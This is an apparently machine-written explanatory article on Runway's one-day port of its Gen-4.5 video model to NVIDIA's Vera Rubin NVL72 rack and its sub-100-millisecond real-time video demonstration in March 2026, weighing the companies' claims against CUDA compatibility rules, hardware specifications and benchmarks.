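# Runway's Gen-4.5 on NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 and the real-time video demonstration of March 2026

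## What Runway and NVIDIA announced in January and March 2026

Runway, a New York company that develops AI models for generating video, trains and runs them on NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Early in 2026 the two companies presented two pieces of joint work on the Vera Rubin NVL72, a new liquid-cooled NVIDIA rack that joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) into one computer. On 5 January Runway announced that it had moved its Gen-4.5 video model onto the rack within a day. In March, at NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose, it showed a different, still unnamed model on the same hardware. The model's first frame of high-definition video appeared less than 100 milliseconds after a prompt.

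In January, Runway and NVIDIA announced a port of Gen-4.5 to Vera Rubin NVL72, which means they got the existing software to run correctly on different hardware. In March, they demonstrated real-time generation, in which a model produces frames at least as fast as a viewer watches them, for as long as the video runs. Several reports merged the two events, so readers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Gen-4.5 became instantaneous when Runway moved it to a new computer in March.

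### Gen-4.5 and its ranking

Runway released Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025, at first as a text-to-video model, which generates a short clip from a written description. In the release announcement, Runway (2025) called it the world's top-rated video model, based on its score of 1,247 points in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Runway also acknowledged some faults common in video models. A door might open before anyone pressed the handle, a cup might vanish after something passed in front of it, and badly aimed kicks scored goals too often.

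The ranking is based on votes by users who compare two videos made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. An Elo system, a rating method borrowed from chess, turns the votes into scores. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated D points above another is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their direct comparisons.

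By that formula, Gen-4.5's lead was small. The Decoder gave the scores of 30 November 2025 as 1,247 for Gen-4.5, 1,226 for Google's Veo 3, 1,225 for Kling 2.5 and 1,206 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Its 21-point lead over Veo 3 means Gen-4.5 would win about 53 of 100 comparisons between the two. Gen-4.5 also ranked first only among models judged without sound, according to ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* (2025). Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, boasted of beating trillion-dollar corporations with a team of 100 people, ForkLog reported.

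The lead was also brief. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, released in January 2026, entered the ranking above Gen-4.5. On 6 April, Magic Hour (2026), a vendor that collates several rankings, placed Gen-4.5 eighth with 1,227 points. Around mid-May, Infer's *Where models stand* again placed it eighth, now with 1,216 points, the latest exact figure available. The May placing is probably too high, because Infer seems to have left out many models. It ranked Alibaba's Wan 2.6 tenth with 1,189 points, whereas Magic Hour had placed the same model twentieth with the same score a few weeks earlier. In the April table, 1,216 points would have put Gen-4.5 between twelfth and fifteenth.

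### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Gen-4.5 is a diffusion model. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT 3 Moment* also describes Veo, Kling and ByteDance's Seedance as diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding noise to real videos and teaching it to remove that noise. At inference, when the trained model produces output, it starts from pure noise and removes it in the same way to generate a new video.

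The model works on compressed video rather than pixels. A separate network compresses video along height, width and time into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. To make a new clip, the computer fills a latent large enough for the whole clip with random numbers. The model takes this noisy latent and the user's prompt and estimates how to change every number so that the latent resembles a real video that fits the prompt slightly more closely. The computer applies the changes and passes the result through the model again. After the last of these denoising steps, a decoder expands the latent into frames.

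Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes using a variant called flow matching. In its usual form, training mixes the latent x of a real video with noise ε according to z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives z, t and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the video towards the noise. Generation starts at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in N steps until t reaches 0. The prediction changes along the way, so a few large steps tend to cause errors that many small steps would avoid. Each step requires one full pass through the model.

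An ordinary clip generator runs every pass over all the frames together. Early frames can therefore depend on later ones, which helps keep objects and movements consistent, but no frame is finished before the others. With N passes of s seconds each, the viewer waits N × s seconds, plus decoding time, before seeing anything. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) treats this design as a limitation of today's leading models, however good their output.

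The wait for a video varies a good deal. Runway describes it as a few seconds or minutes. Magic Hour lists times from about 40 to 115 seconds for generators ranked near Gen-4.5, but leaves the time for Gen-4.5 blank. Other accounts of Gen-4.5's speed conflict. PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time* says the model takes several seconds per clip, while Runway's *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface* says it generated scenes in minutes. Clip length and resolution could explain the difference, but neither article specifies them.

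### The January port

At its release, Gen-4.5 ran on NVIDIA's Hopper and newer Blackwell GPUs. Rubin is the next generation. In its 5 January announcement, Runway (2026) wrote that it had ported the model from Hopper to Vera Rubin NVL72 "within a single day" and called Gen-4.5 the first video model to run on the new platform.

Runway concluded from the port that NVIDIA's GPU generations are compatible with one another and that Rubin is ready for video generation in production and at scale. The successful one-day move is fair evidence of compatibility, since NVIDIA's software handles much of the work of moving a program from one generation to the next. The evidence that Rubin is ready is much weaker, because Runway published no generation time on the new rack, no comparison with Hopper, no count of the GPUs it used and no test of whether the clips were equally good. The announcement's one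 performance figure, 50 petaflops of inference compute per GPU (50 million billion operations a second), is a specification of the chip, not a measurement of Runway's model running on it.

In the January text, Runway wrote that the Rubin platform accelerates real-time generation and that GWM-1 simulates environments in real time, but it did not claim that Gen-4.5 itself had become a real-time model on the new rack. GWM-1 is a family of world models, which simulate an environment and respond to actions in it. Runway had presented the family on 11 December 2025, more than three weeks before it announced the port. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model built on top of Gen-4.5 that generates frame by frame, runs in real time and takes camera movements, robot commands or audio as input.

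### The March demonstration

GTC ran from 16 to 19 March 2026. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented the Vera Rubin platform in the keynote on the first day. NVIDIA's (2026) account of the keynote does not mention Runway. *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms* dates the demonstration to 18 March. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time*, published on 23 March, gives the date only as "last week", which is consistent with 18 March but does not confirm it.

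Runway called the demonstration a research preview. According to a close paraphrase of the announcement in the newsletter Creators Toolbox, Runway developed the model with NVIDIA to run on the Vera Rubin architecture, and the model generated HD video with a time to first frame under 0.1 seconds. Runway gave no release date or price. RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) describes the preview in almost the same words, so both probably drew on the same text by Runway. New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* names Runway as its source. None of these reports describes independent timing of the model, so the 0.1-second figure is best read as Runway's own.

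PetaPixel's pictures of the demonstration show a brown-haired woman in a black top who changes pose and expression as someone enters new prompts. PhotoWorkout compares the model to a game engine because it streams frames continuously instead of delivering a finished file as a clip generator does. Both sites repeat a warning from the website Interesting Engineering that characters tend to drift from their original appearance as generation continues.

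The announcement left out most of what an engineer would need to interpret the 100-millisecond figure. Runway did not disclose the model's size, and a small model can be fast even on ordinary hardware. It gave the resolution only as "HD", which can mean either 1280 × 720 pixels or 1920 × 1080, which is 2.25 times as many. It also did not give the frame rate. At 24 frames per second, a model has about 42 milliseconds per frame on average, and a fast first frame does not guarantee that later frames will keep to that schedule.

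Runway also did not say how many GPUs the demonstration used. New Atlas lists 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, but those are the contents of a full rack, and Runway may have used all of it or a small part. It is also unclear where the delay was measured. The delay is shorter if measured when the GPU finishes a frame than when the frame appears on a viewer's screen, because video compression, the network and the display each add time. The model's starting input is uncertain too. Most reports mention a prompt, but New Atlas captions its picture "From a still image to video on demand", which would mean that the model already had a picture of the character.

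Runway has disclosed more about a later system, Runway Characters, its product for live conversation with a generated figure. Runway said the system has about 57 billion parameters and generates 704 × 1088 video at 24 frames per second, using four Hopper-generation H100 GPUs per session, according to *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

### How the port came to be dated to March

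On 20 March the news site NewsBytes presented the one-day port as new and linked it to real-time generation. The port was already ten weeks old, and TestingCatalog's *Runway launches Gen-4.5 and GWM-1 models on NVIDIA Rubin* had covered it in the first week of January. Readers who relied on NewsBytes would think that the port took place at GTC and that the demonstration used Gen-4.5. The newsletter jerrodlew, writing about a Runway event in New York, also confused the models, stating that Gen-4.5 now generates video in under 100 milliseconds. Some coverage also cited 2.3 kW per GPU, a hardware power figure that was not measured on Runway's model.

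RCTV's roundup, also of 20 March, makes a different mistake. It correctly gives the conference dates and describes the demonstrated model as new, but it reports, as a previously unannounced detail, that Runway was running Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin "ahead of its public release", and it advises readers to watch for a launch. Subscribers had been using Gen-4.5 since December, and Runway had announced the port in January. The roundup also quotes Valenzuela praising Rubin CPX as a major leap in performance. Rubin CPX is a separate NVIDIA chip, designed for very long inputs and for video, so the quote is not evidence about a demonstration on the NVL72. RCTV itself notes that the chip was absent from Huang's keynote slides.

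Some of the confusion began with Runway's January announcement, which covered the port of Gen-4.5, the real-time abilities of GWM-1 and the promise of real-time video on Rubin within a few paragraphs of one another. TestingCatalog's summary said that Gen-4.5 "is designed for real-time, high-fidelity video generation", attributing a property of the platform to the model. It also said Runway was deploying GWM-1 on the rack, although Runway had only given GWM-1 as an example of the work that Rubin should speed up. PhotoWorkout kept the January port and the March model apart, but it illustrated the March model with Valenzuela's January remarks about GWM-1. Its statement that the new model builds on GWM-1 may be correct, but those remarks cannot establish it.

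Richard Kerris, NVIDIA's vice president for media and entertainment, told the Runway AI Summit in New York that Runway had got Gen-4.5 running in a day and that the results "blew us all away". In the next sentence, he called this a milestone for real-time generative AI. Runway's write-up of the talk distinguishes more carefully between the models. According to the write-up, Gen-4.5 had taken minutes to generate a scene three months earlier, while "the new model", accelerated by Vera Rubin, does so instantly. Because this compares two different models on two different generations of hardware, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Vera Rubin.

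## What it means to port a model in a day

When engineers port an AI model to new hardware, they keep its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and change only the software that does the arithmetic. How much Runway achieved in one day depends on what it counted as a finished port, which could mean at least four things.

A ported model may simply run, so that an engineer can enter a prompt on the new machine and get a video. Its output may also match the old hardware's closely enough that a customer would not notice the move. Engineers may have tuned the software so that the model runs about as fast as the new chip allows. Or the company may serve customers from the new machines, which means handling many requests at once, week after week, and recovering from faults. These achievements need not come in that order, since a company could serve customers reliably with untuned software.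 An engineer may get a model running in a day and then spend months on speed and reliability.

### What the two companies' statements support

The statements from Runway and NVIDIA support the claim that Gen-4.5 ran. In January, Runway spoke of "seamless backward compatibility", meaning that a newer chip runs programs written for an older one, and of "production readiness". Runway quotes Richard Kerris of NVIDIA as using the phrase "bring their 4.5 software up in a day" in a later talk. Hardware engineers use "bring-up" to mean first getting a new system working, before making it fast or dependable.

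Kerris's praise for the results suggests that the clips looked good, arrived quickly, or both, but it doesn't show how they compared with clips from older GPUs.

To show that the port preserved Gen-4.5's quality, Runway would have to compare many clips from both machines, for instance with the kind of blind vote that produced the model's ranking. Comparing one pair of clips would not be enough, because the same prompt and starting noise might give a different but equally good clip on Rubin. Processors round numbers, and a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order will round them slightly differently. According to the notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5*, a release of its software for programming GPUs, matrix multiplications do not give bit-identical results across programs, toolchains or GPU architectures. A diffusion model feeds the result of each denoising step into the next,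 so a tiny early difference can grow into a visible one.

Software can also run but produce incorrect results. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* fixed two faults that could cause this. One made cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, ignore a scaling factor when it multiplied numbers in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. The other had been in the compiler since version 12.8 and could leave stale or corrupted values in some GPU kernels, the small programs that each do one operation on a GPU. Version 13.5 fixed another fault, which caused intermittent illegal memory accesses on Blackwell and newer chips. There is no sign that any of these affected Gen-4.5, but an engineer could easily miss an intermittent fault in a day of testing.

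Kerris said in the January announcement that Runway's "rapid integration" of the model showed the platform was ready for the next generation of creative and physical AI. Both companies thus treated a quick start as evidence that the platform could run dependably in production, but neither reported a customer served from Rubin, a test under load or an error rate. Runway's write-up of Kerris's talk also calls the collaboration a stress test of the platform, but it doesn't describe the heavy load that a stress test involves.

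### From the model's code down to the chip

A one-day port is plausible because most of a model's software does not refer to any particular chip. Developers usually write the model in a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for Python. A line of PyTorch code that multiplies two matrices can stay the same on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

PyTorch passes much of the heavy arithmetic to NVIDIA's libraries. In a migration guide for Blackwell, NVIDIA told developers that cuBLAS and cuFFT, a library for Fourier transforms, would run on any new GPU architecture. NVIDIA still strongly recommended upgrading them, because each generation needs different optimizations to reach full speed. It also warned that cuBLAS's new low-precision formats would carry over only to a limited extent. TensorRT, another NVIDIA tool, turns a trained model into a fast program called an engine. A normal engine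 contains only machine code, so engineers generally have to rebuild it for a new GPU generation.

The libraries consist largely of kernels. AI companies also write their own kernels, because one designed for a specific chip can be much faster than a general one. They may write them in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in OpenAI's Triton, which leaves more chip-specific decisions to a compiler. Triton kernels can move between chip generations fairly easily. NVIDIA reported that Triton kernels for attention, the operation in which a model compares parts of its input with one another, ran up to 1.5 times as fast on Blackwell as on Hopper, with no code changes.

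Before a GPU can run a kernel, a compiler has to translate it, usually in two stages. It first produces PTX, an intermediate code for a generalised NVIDIA GPU, then turns the PTX into machine code for a specific model. Developers can pack PTX and several versions of the machine code into one file, as NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains.

According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), when a program launches a kernel, NVIDIA's software looks in the file for machine code that suits the GPU. If it finds none, it compiles the PTX on the spot, which takes some time, and the driver (the software that controls the GPU) usually keeps the result for later launches. If the file has no usable PTX either, the launch fails.

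Whether code can run on a GPU depends on the GPU's compute capability, a version number assigned by NVIDIA. Hopper has 9.0, the data-centre versions of Blackwell have 10.0 and 10.3, and Rubin has 10.7. Machine code compiled for one GPU runs only on GPUs with the same number before the point and an equal or higher number after it. Blackwell machine code can therefore run on Rubin, but Hopper machine code cannot run on Blackwell or Rubin. Ordinary PTX works on any later generation.

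NVIDIA illustrated the difference with a kernel that prints a greeting, run on a GPU with compute capability 8.9. The kernel worked when the file contained PTX for compute capability 7.5. When the file contained only machine code for 7.5, the kernel never launched, but the program had no error checks, so it still ran to the end and printed everything except the greeting.

The rule for PTX has an important exception. With Hopper, NVIDIA introduced some instructions, mostly for the Tensor Cores (the GPU's units for matrix multiplication), that it doesn't guarantee on any other architecture. Developers who use them must compile for a target called 90a, and then neither the PTX nor the machine code runs on later generations. For Blackwell, NVIDIA added a less restrictive target, 100f. Code compiled for it can use many of the special instructions and still run on later GPUs whose compute capability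 begins with 10, including Rubin.

| Form of the kernel | On Blackwell (10.0) | On Rubin (10.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper machine code | Does not run | Does not run |
| Ordinary Hopper PTX | Runs once the driver has compiled it | Runs once the driver has compiled it |
| Hopper-specific code (90a) | Does not run | Does not run |
| Blackwell machine code, ordinary or for the family (100f) | Runs | Runs |
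| Code for one Blackwell version only (100a) | Runs | Does not run |

Code that does not run as is may still need little work. Engineers who have the source code can often just recompile it. Libraries such as CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of building blocks for fast matrix kernels, also include fallback code for GPUs that lack Hopper's special instructions. Engineers must rewrite a kernel when it depends on those instructions and has no fallback, or when the fallback is too slow.

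They can check for some of these problems before they have the new chip. NVIDIA's compatibility guide describes a setting that makes the software ignore all machine code and compile the PTX instead. If the program still works, it should be able to run on the new chip. But the test misses Hopper-specific PTX when run on a Hopper machine, because that code compiles normally there and fails only on Blackwell or Rubin.

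### Did the port start from Hopper or from Blackwell?

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explain why moving from Hopper to Blackwell was so laborious. Hopper's kernels "don't run on Blackwell at all", they write, so engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Rubin, however, can run Blackwell kernels from the important libraries, including CUTLASS, DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. Taken literally, the remark about Hopper is too broad, since ordinary Hopper PTX does run on Blackwell, but it holds for kernels built around Hopper's special matrix instructions, which are the ones that matter most for speed.

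This makes Runway's claim puzzling. The company said it had ported Gen-4.5 "from NVIDIA Hopper" to Rubin in a day, which would mean crossing the boundary where the fastest kernels stop working. Yet five weeks earlier, Runway had written on its Gen-4.5 launch page that inference already ran on both Hopper and Blackwell.

Runway's engineers probably used the Blackwell version of the software. They would have finished the hard rewriting before December and could reuse the result on Rubin. "Hopper" might then refer to the GPUs Runway usually ran the model on, or it might be a simplification in the announcement. If the engineers did use the Blackwell version, the one-day figure is believable, but it leaves out the earlier and harder move to Blackwell. The port would also be evidence of compatibility only between Blackwell and Rubin, whereas Runway claimed compatibility across NVIDIA's GPU generations.

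Alternatively, Runway may have started from the Hopper version. If that version relied mainly on PyTorch, NVIDIA's libraries and Triton, most of it would have run on Rubin once NVIDIA supplied compatible libraries. Engineers could have replaced any specialised Hopper kernels with slower fallbacks. Gen-4.5 would then have run within a day, though perhaps far below the speed Rubin allows.

The day may also cover only the last stage of a longer job. On the launch page, Runway wrote that it had worked extensively with NVIDIA on optimizing video diffusion models, from training efficiency to inference speed. Whichever version Runway started from, NVIDIA's engineers could have prepared kernels for Rubin before the day began. Runway has not said which explanation is right. A list of the kernels that Gen-4.5 used on Rubin would largely settle the question.

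### When Rubin's software became public

In January, developers who were not NVIDIA partners had no public software for Rubin. The first public version was a developer preview of CUDA 13.4. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for the preview are dated 16 July. A week later, Ibarra and colleagues reported that NVIDIA had also contributed Rubin support to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, a program for serving language models.

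Work on the open-source tools was still going on at that point. On 28 July, Durgadoss R (2026) approved *Add Rubin extensions to tcgen05.commit*, which adds Rubin features to LLVM, a widely used compiler project. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* lists GPU generations only up to Blackwell for that release.

Runway may have needed less special software than these dates suggest. Blackwell machine code can run on Rubin, so a build of PyTorch for Blackwell could in principle have worked on the new rack. But according to the July release notes, newly supported hardware requires driver 616 or higher, which NVIDIA distributed separately from the toolkit. Runway therefore almost certainly had an unreleased driver from NVIDIA in January, as well as access to the rack, and quite possibly unreleased libraries and help from NVIDIA's engineers. This is consistent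 with Runway's description of itself as NVIDIA's major partner at the launch of Vera Rubin. An ordinary customer could not have repeated the port at the time, and no outsider could have checked it.

The July documents also make Runway's phrase "production readiness" look premature. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* offers "functional support" for Rubin so that developers can begin porting their applications, six months after Runway announced a finished port. In the release notes, NVIDIA tells developers not to use the preview for production or benchmarking, forbids them to publish performance data from it, and lists optimizations for specific architectures as incomplete or disabled.

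The hardware was at an early stage too. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July that Vera Rubin was still in early bring-up. The cloud company CoreWeave had just published test results from the system, but they came from a pre-production rack without the network that would connect it to other racks.

General availability came on 4 November, with CUDA 13.5. NVIDIA (2026) then described its Rubin support as "ready for enterprise production", ten months after Runway had called the platform ready for production at scale. Large partners may well have had better software than the public preview, so the dates do not prove that Runway's January system was not ready for customers. But a day's work on unreleased software could hardly show that it was, so Runway's claim is better read as a forecast.

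### Valenzuela's early speed gains

Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, told the interviewer Jon Fortt that early testing on Rubin showed "meaningful inference speed gains" and improved efficiency, according to *Cris Valenzuela*, an AI-assisted summary of their conversation. These gains would allow longer and more coherent videos with less hardware. The summary also attributes the one-day port to backward compatibility. It gives no figures, and since an AI system helped to write it, the wording may not be Valenzuela's own.

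Some gain is easy to believe, since Rubin is two generations newer than Hopper and the Triton result shows that even unchanged code can speed up on a newer chip. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret without a baseline. A comparison with Hopper would probably make Rubin look much better than a comparison with Blackwell, on which Gen-4.5 already ran. If Runway also switched to a number format with fewer bits for the Rubin test, some of the gain would come from lower precision, and the company would have to show that the clips' quality had not dropped.

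"Less hardware" is also ambiguous. It could mean fewer GPUs, but a newer GPU usually costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for one in NVIDIA's GB200 Blackwell rack. At those prices, a Rubin GPU would have to generate about 1.9 times as much video per hour before each clip became cheaper. The missing figure is important because, according to Fortt, Valenzuela considers this kind of efficiency central to keeping Runway's costs per video viable.

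Porting a model to a faster chip does not change its weights. The extra speed and memory can make longer clips practical, but the promised improvement in coherence, such as a character still looking the same at the end of a clip, depends largely on how Runway trained the model.

Early tests could also understate how well Gen-4.5 can run on Rubin. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* tells developers to make sure their programs are compatible before they tune for performance, and a one-day port leaves little time for tuning. Ibarra and colleagues expect reused Blackwell kernels to help companies reach the market quickly, but say engineers will have to tune and rewrite kernels to get top speed from Rubin.

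Some of that speed depends on features that older kernels would not use automatically. According to NVIDIA, Rubin's matrix units take in twice as much data per step along one dimension, and a kernel can start as soon as the data it needs is ready instead of waiting for a larger part of the previous kernel's work. Rubin can also skip some of the arithmetic in attention by keeping only two of every four intermediate scores. NVIDIA calls this safe, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that it has published no accuracy data. They also saw no sign that CoreWeave had used the feature in its July tests, half a year after Runway's port.

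## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and its 2.3 kW GPUs

Runway used the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack for both the port and the demonstration. Its 72 Rubin GPUs do nearly all of a video model's arithmetic, while its 36 Vera CPUs feed them work and handle tasks such as receiving prompts. Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, a very fast memory right beside the processor. NVLink 6, a set of direct connections inside the rack, lets every GPU exchange data with every other, so several can work on one frame.

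### What each part does for a video model

NVIDIA published the rack's specifications in January 2026 and lowered the memory and NVLink speeds in October. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that NVIDIA made the change quietly, by editing its specification sheet. An NVIDIA representative then told the website Wccftech that the old figures were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). SemiAnalysis had already predicted that the first GPUs would reach only about 20 TB/s, because memory makers were struggling to meet NVIDIA's 22 TB/s target.

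The table combines NVIDIA's current figures with the older ones given in PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

| Specification | January 2026 | Since October 2026 | Main use in video generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic per GPU | 50 petaflops | 50 petaflops | Carrying out the denoising steps |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB | Holding the weights and data about past frames |
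| Memory speed per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Bringing the weights to the arithmetic units |
| NVLink speed per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | Sharing one frame's work among GPUs |
| NVLink speed, whole rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | Sharing one frame's work among GPUs |

A GPU reaches the 50 petaflops cited in Runway's January announcement only when the model uses the 4-bit NVFP4 format and the chip can skip part of the arithmetic because some of the numbers are zero. NVIDIA calls this a sparse rate. Its dense rates, which assume no skipping, are 35 petaflops in NVFP4 (a figure it lists for training), 17.5 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 4 in 16-bit formats. If 4-bit numbers degraded the image too much and Runway had to use FP8, each GPU would offer about a third of the advertised speed.

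The GPU's memory has to hold the model's weights and, if the model streams video, data about past frames so that new frames match them. In FP8, which uses one byte per weight, the roughly 57 billion weights of Runway Characters would fill about 57 GB. That would leave 231 GB free on a Rubin GPU, compared with 23 GB on an 80 GB H100.

The GPU also has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units for every pass through the model. At 19.2 TB/s, reading 57 GB takes about 3 milliseconds. Whether this slows video generation depends on how much arithmetic the GPU does with each weight.

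In FP8, a Rubin GPU can do about 911 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model typically uses each weight for two operations, a multiplication and an addition, at every position in the latent. In a pass over more than about 456 positions, the arithmetic therefore takes longer than reading the weights. If each latent position covers 16 × 16 pixels, a common choice, one 704 × 1088 frame from Runway Characters has 2,992 positions. Even at a much stronger compression of 32 × 32 pixels, it has 748. Arithmetic is likely to limit the speed of such a model, so NVIDIA's cut in memory speed probably makes little difference.

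NVLink matters when one GPU can't finish a frame in time and several have to split the work. Each GPU calculates a part, and they exchange intermediate results many times during every pass. These exchanges take time, so doubling the number of GPUs less than doubles the speed.

NVIDIA's results in MLPerf, a standard suite of AI speed tests, suggest how large the loss can be. In NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, a server with eight B300 GPUs, an upgraded version of Blackwell, takes 17.98 seconds to make one video with Wan 2.2, Alibaba's text-to-video model. A GB300 NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs of the same generation, takes 5.81 seconds. If all 72 worked on the video, which NVIDIA doesn't specify, nine times as many GPUs produced it only about three times as fast.

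### Rubin compared with the H100

NVIDIA specifies about 1.98 petaflops of dense FP8 arithmetic for the standard data-centre version of the H100, the Hopper chip. Rubin's 17.5 petaflops is about 8.8 times as much. In 16-bit formats, the H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops, and Rubin is only about four times as fast. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 5.7 times the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

For a model whose speed depends on arithmetic, switching from the H100 to Rubin alone would increase speed at most about fourfold if the model stays in 16-bit formats, and about ninefold if it stays in FP8. The 25-fold ratio between Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops and the H100's 1.98 compares sparse 4-bit arithmetic with dense 8-bit arithmetic.

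Models often speed up less on a newer GPU than the increase in its rated speed. According to NVIDIA, Stable Video Diffusion, an older model that turns a still image into a short clip, takes 16.0 seconds on one H100 and 8.6 seconds on one B200, a Blackwell GPU. The B200 is therefore 1.9 times as fast on this model, although its rated arithmetic speed is about 2.3 times that of the H100.

### CoreWeave's measurements in July 2026

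CoreWeave published the first measured performance of a Vera Rubin rack in July, four months after Runway's demonstration. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on Vera Rubin NVL72 and on GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. It reported that Vera Rubin generated ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second per megawatt as GB200, with each user receiving text at the same speed.

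Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. CoreWeave used NVFP4 on both racks and several techniques for speeding up language models, such as predicting several tokens at once. In its power figure, CoreWeave included all the GPUs, even those that only processed the input, but counted only the output tokens.

Ibarra and colleagues, who had not verified CoreWeave's numbers independently, showed how much the tenfold lead depends on the baseline. CoreWeave's GB200 results dated from 2025, when the software for that rack was still immature. Ibarra and colleagues added their own results from July 2026, including some for the GB300. Rubin's lead in tokens per megawatt then looked like this:

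| Tokens per second for each user | Lead over GB200 with 2025 software | Lead over GB300 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3 times | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 times |

The 5.4-fold lead is inflated because it was measured at 300 tokens per second, the very edge of what the GB300 can do, where its total output collapses. Ibarra and colleagues describe it as a lead over the GB200 in their introduction, but over the GB300 in their detailed results. Vera Rubin's advantage per dollar is smaller, since each GPU costs more to run. In July 2026, its cost per token was about two-thirds of the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and one-third at 200 to 250.

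The rack debuted in MLPerf in September with preview submissions that had up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The maximum comes from Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and text, under a time limit of 1.5 seconds. Without a time limit, Rubin had 1.8 times the GB300's throughput on the same model. On DeepSeek R1, Rubin's throughput per GPU was about 1.75 times the GB300's without a time limit and 2.5 times under the strictest one.

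NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises a far larger gain. That figure is for AI agents, which make long series of requests to a language model, so it is weak evidence of the gain for video.

### What the language-model results mean for video

Rubin's lead over Blackwell grows when each user needs a fast answer, which is encouraging for real-time video, though the lead may have a different cause in language models. When a language model serves a few users at high speed, each pass produces only a few tokens, so the GPU spends much of its time reading weights and Rubin's faster memory helps a great deal. A video model computes hundreds or thousands of positions in one pass, so it depends more on arithmetic speed.

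Some of CoreWeave's techniques may not help a video model. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the model, and CoreWeave spread the experts over many GPUs. Runway hasn't said whether its real-time model is also a mixture of experts. CoreWeave also used 4-bit arithmetic, whose effect on Runway's picture quality is unknown.

Tokens per megawatt is also the wrong measure for the March demonstration, because it measures how much work a rack does with its power, while a viewer cares about how soon the next frame arrives. In the MLPerf results for Wan 2.2, higher throughput did not bring a shorter wait. The GB300 rack made 32% more videos per second than the GB200 when working through a large set of prompts, but it took slightly longer to make a single video, 5.81 seconds against 5.73.

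NVIDIA's tables include no Wan 2.2 result for Vera Rubin. One would be more informative than the language-model tests, though Wan 2.2 makes complete clips rather than streaming them frame by frame.

### When customers could use the rack

On 16 March, the week of the demonstration, NVIDIA (2026) announced that partners would offer Vera Rubin products from the second half of the year. CoreWeave described its own installation in early June, five months after Runway's port, as the industry's first. NVIDIA claimed only that CoreWeave was the first AI cloud to get the rack running. NVIDIA itself could have had earlier machines, and Runway most likely used one of those.

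NVIDIA's phrase "full production" does not reliably indicate when customers could get a rack. In March, NVIDIA said the platform's chips were in "full production", but on 31 May NVIDIA (2026) still described Vera Rubin as "ramping into full production". In July, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, though Nebius had only recently received its first one.

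Accounts of the later shipments differ. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026), a guide published by the GPU rental company Thunder Compute, dates the first volume shipments to August. TecStudio reported on 29 October that NVIDIA had begun sending the rack to customers the previous week. The two dates may refer to different stages of the rollout. By mid-November the rack was in use at Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud, although Peterson called it scarce.

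### Where the 2.3 kW figure came from

The figure of 2.3 kW per GPU comes from an early 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which attributed it to the investment bank KeyBanc by way of the social media account @Jukan05. According to that account, NVIDIA had raised the Rubin GPU's power rating from 1.8 kW to 2.3 kW, reportedly to make it markedly faster than AMD's competing MI455X, which observers expected to use about 1.7 kW.

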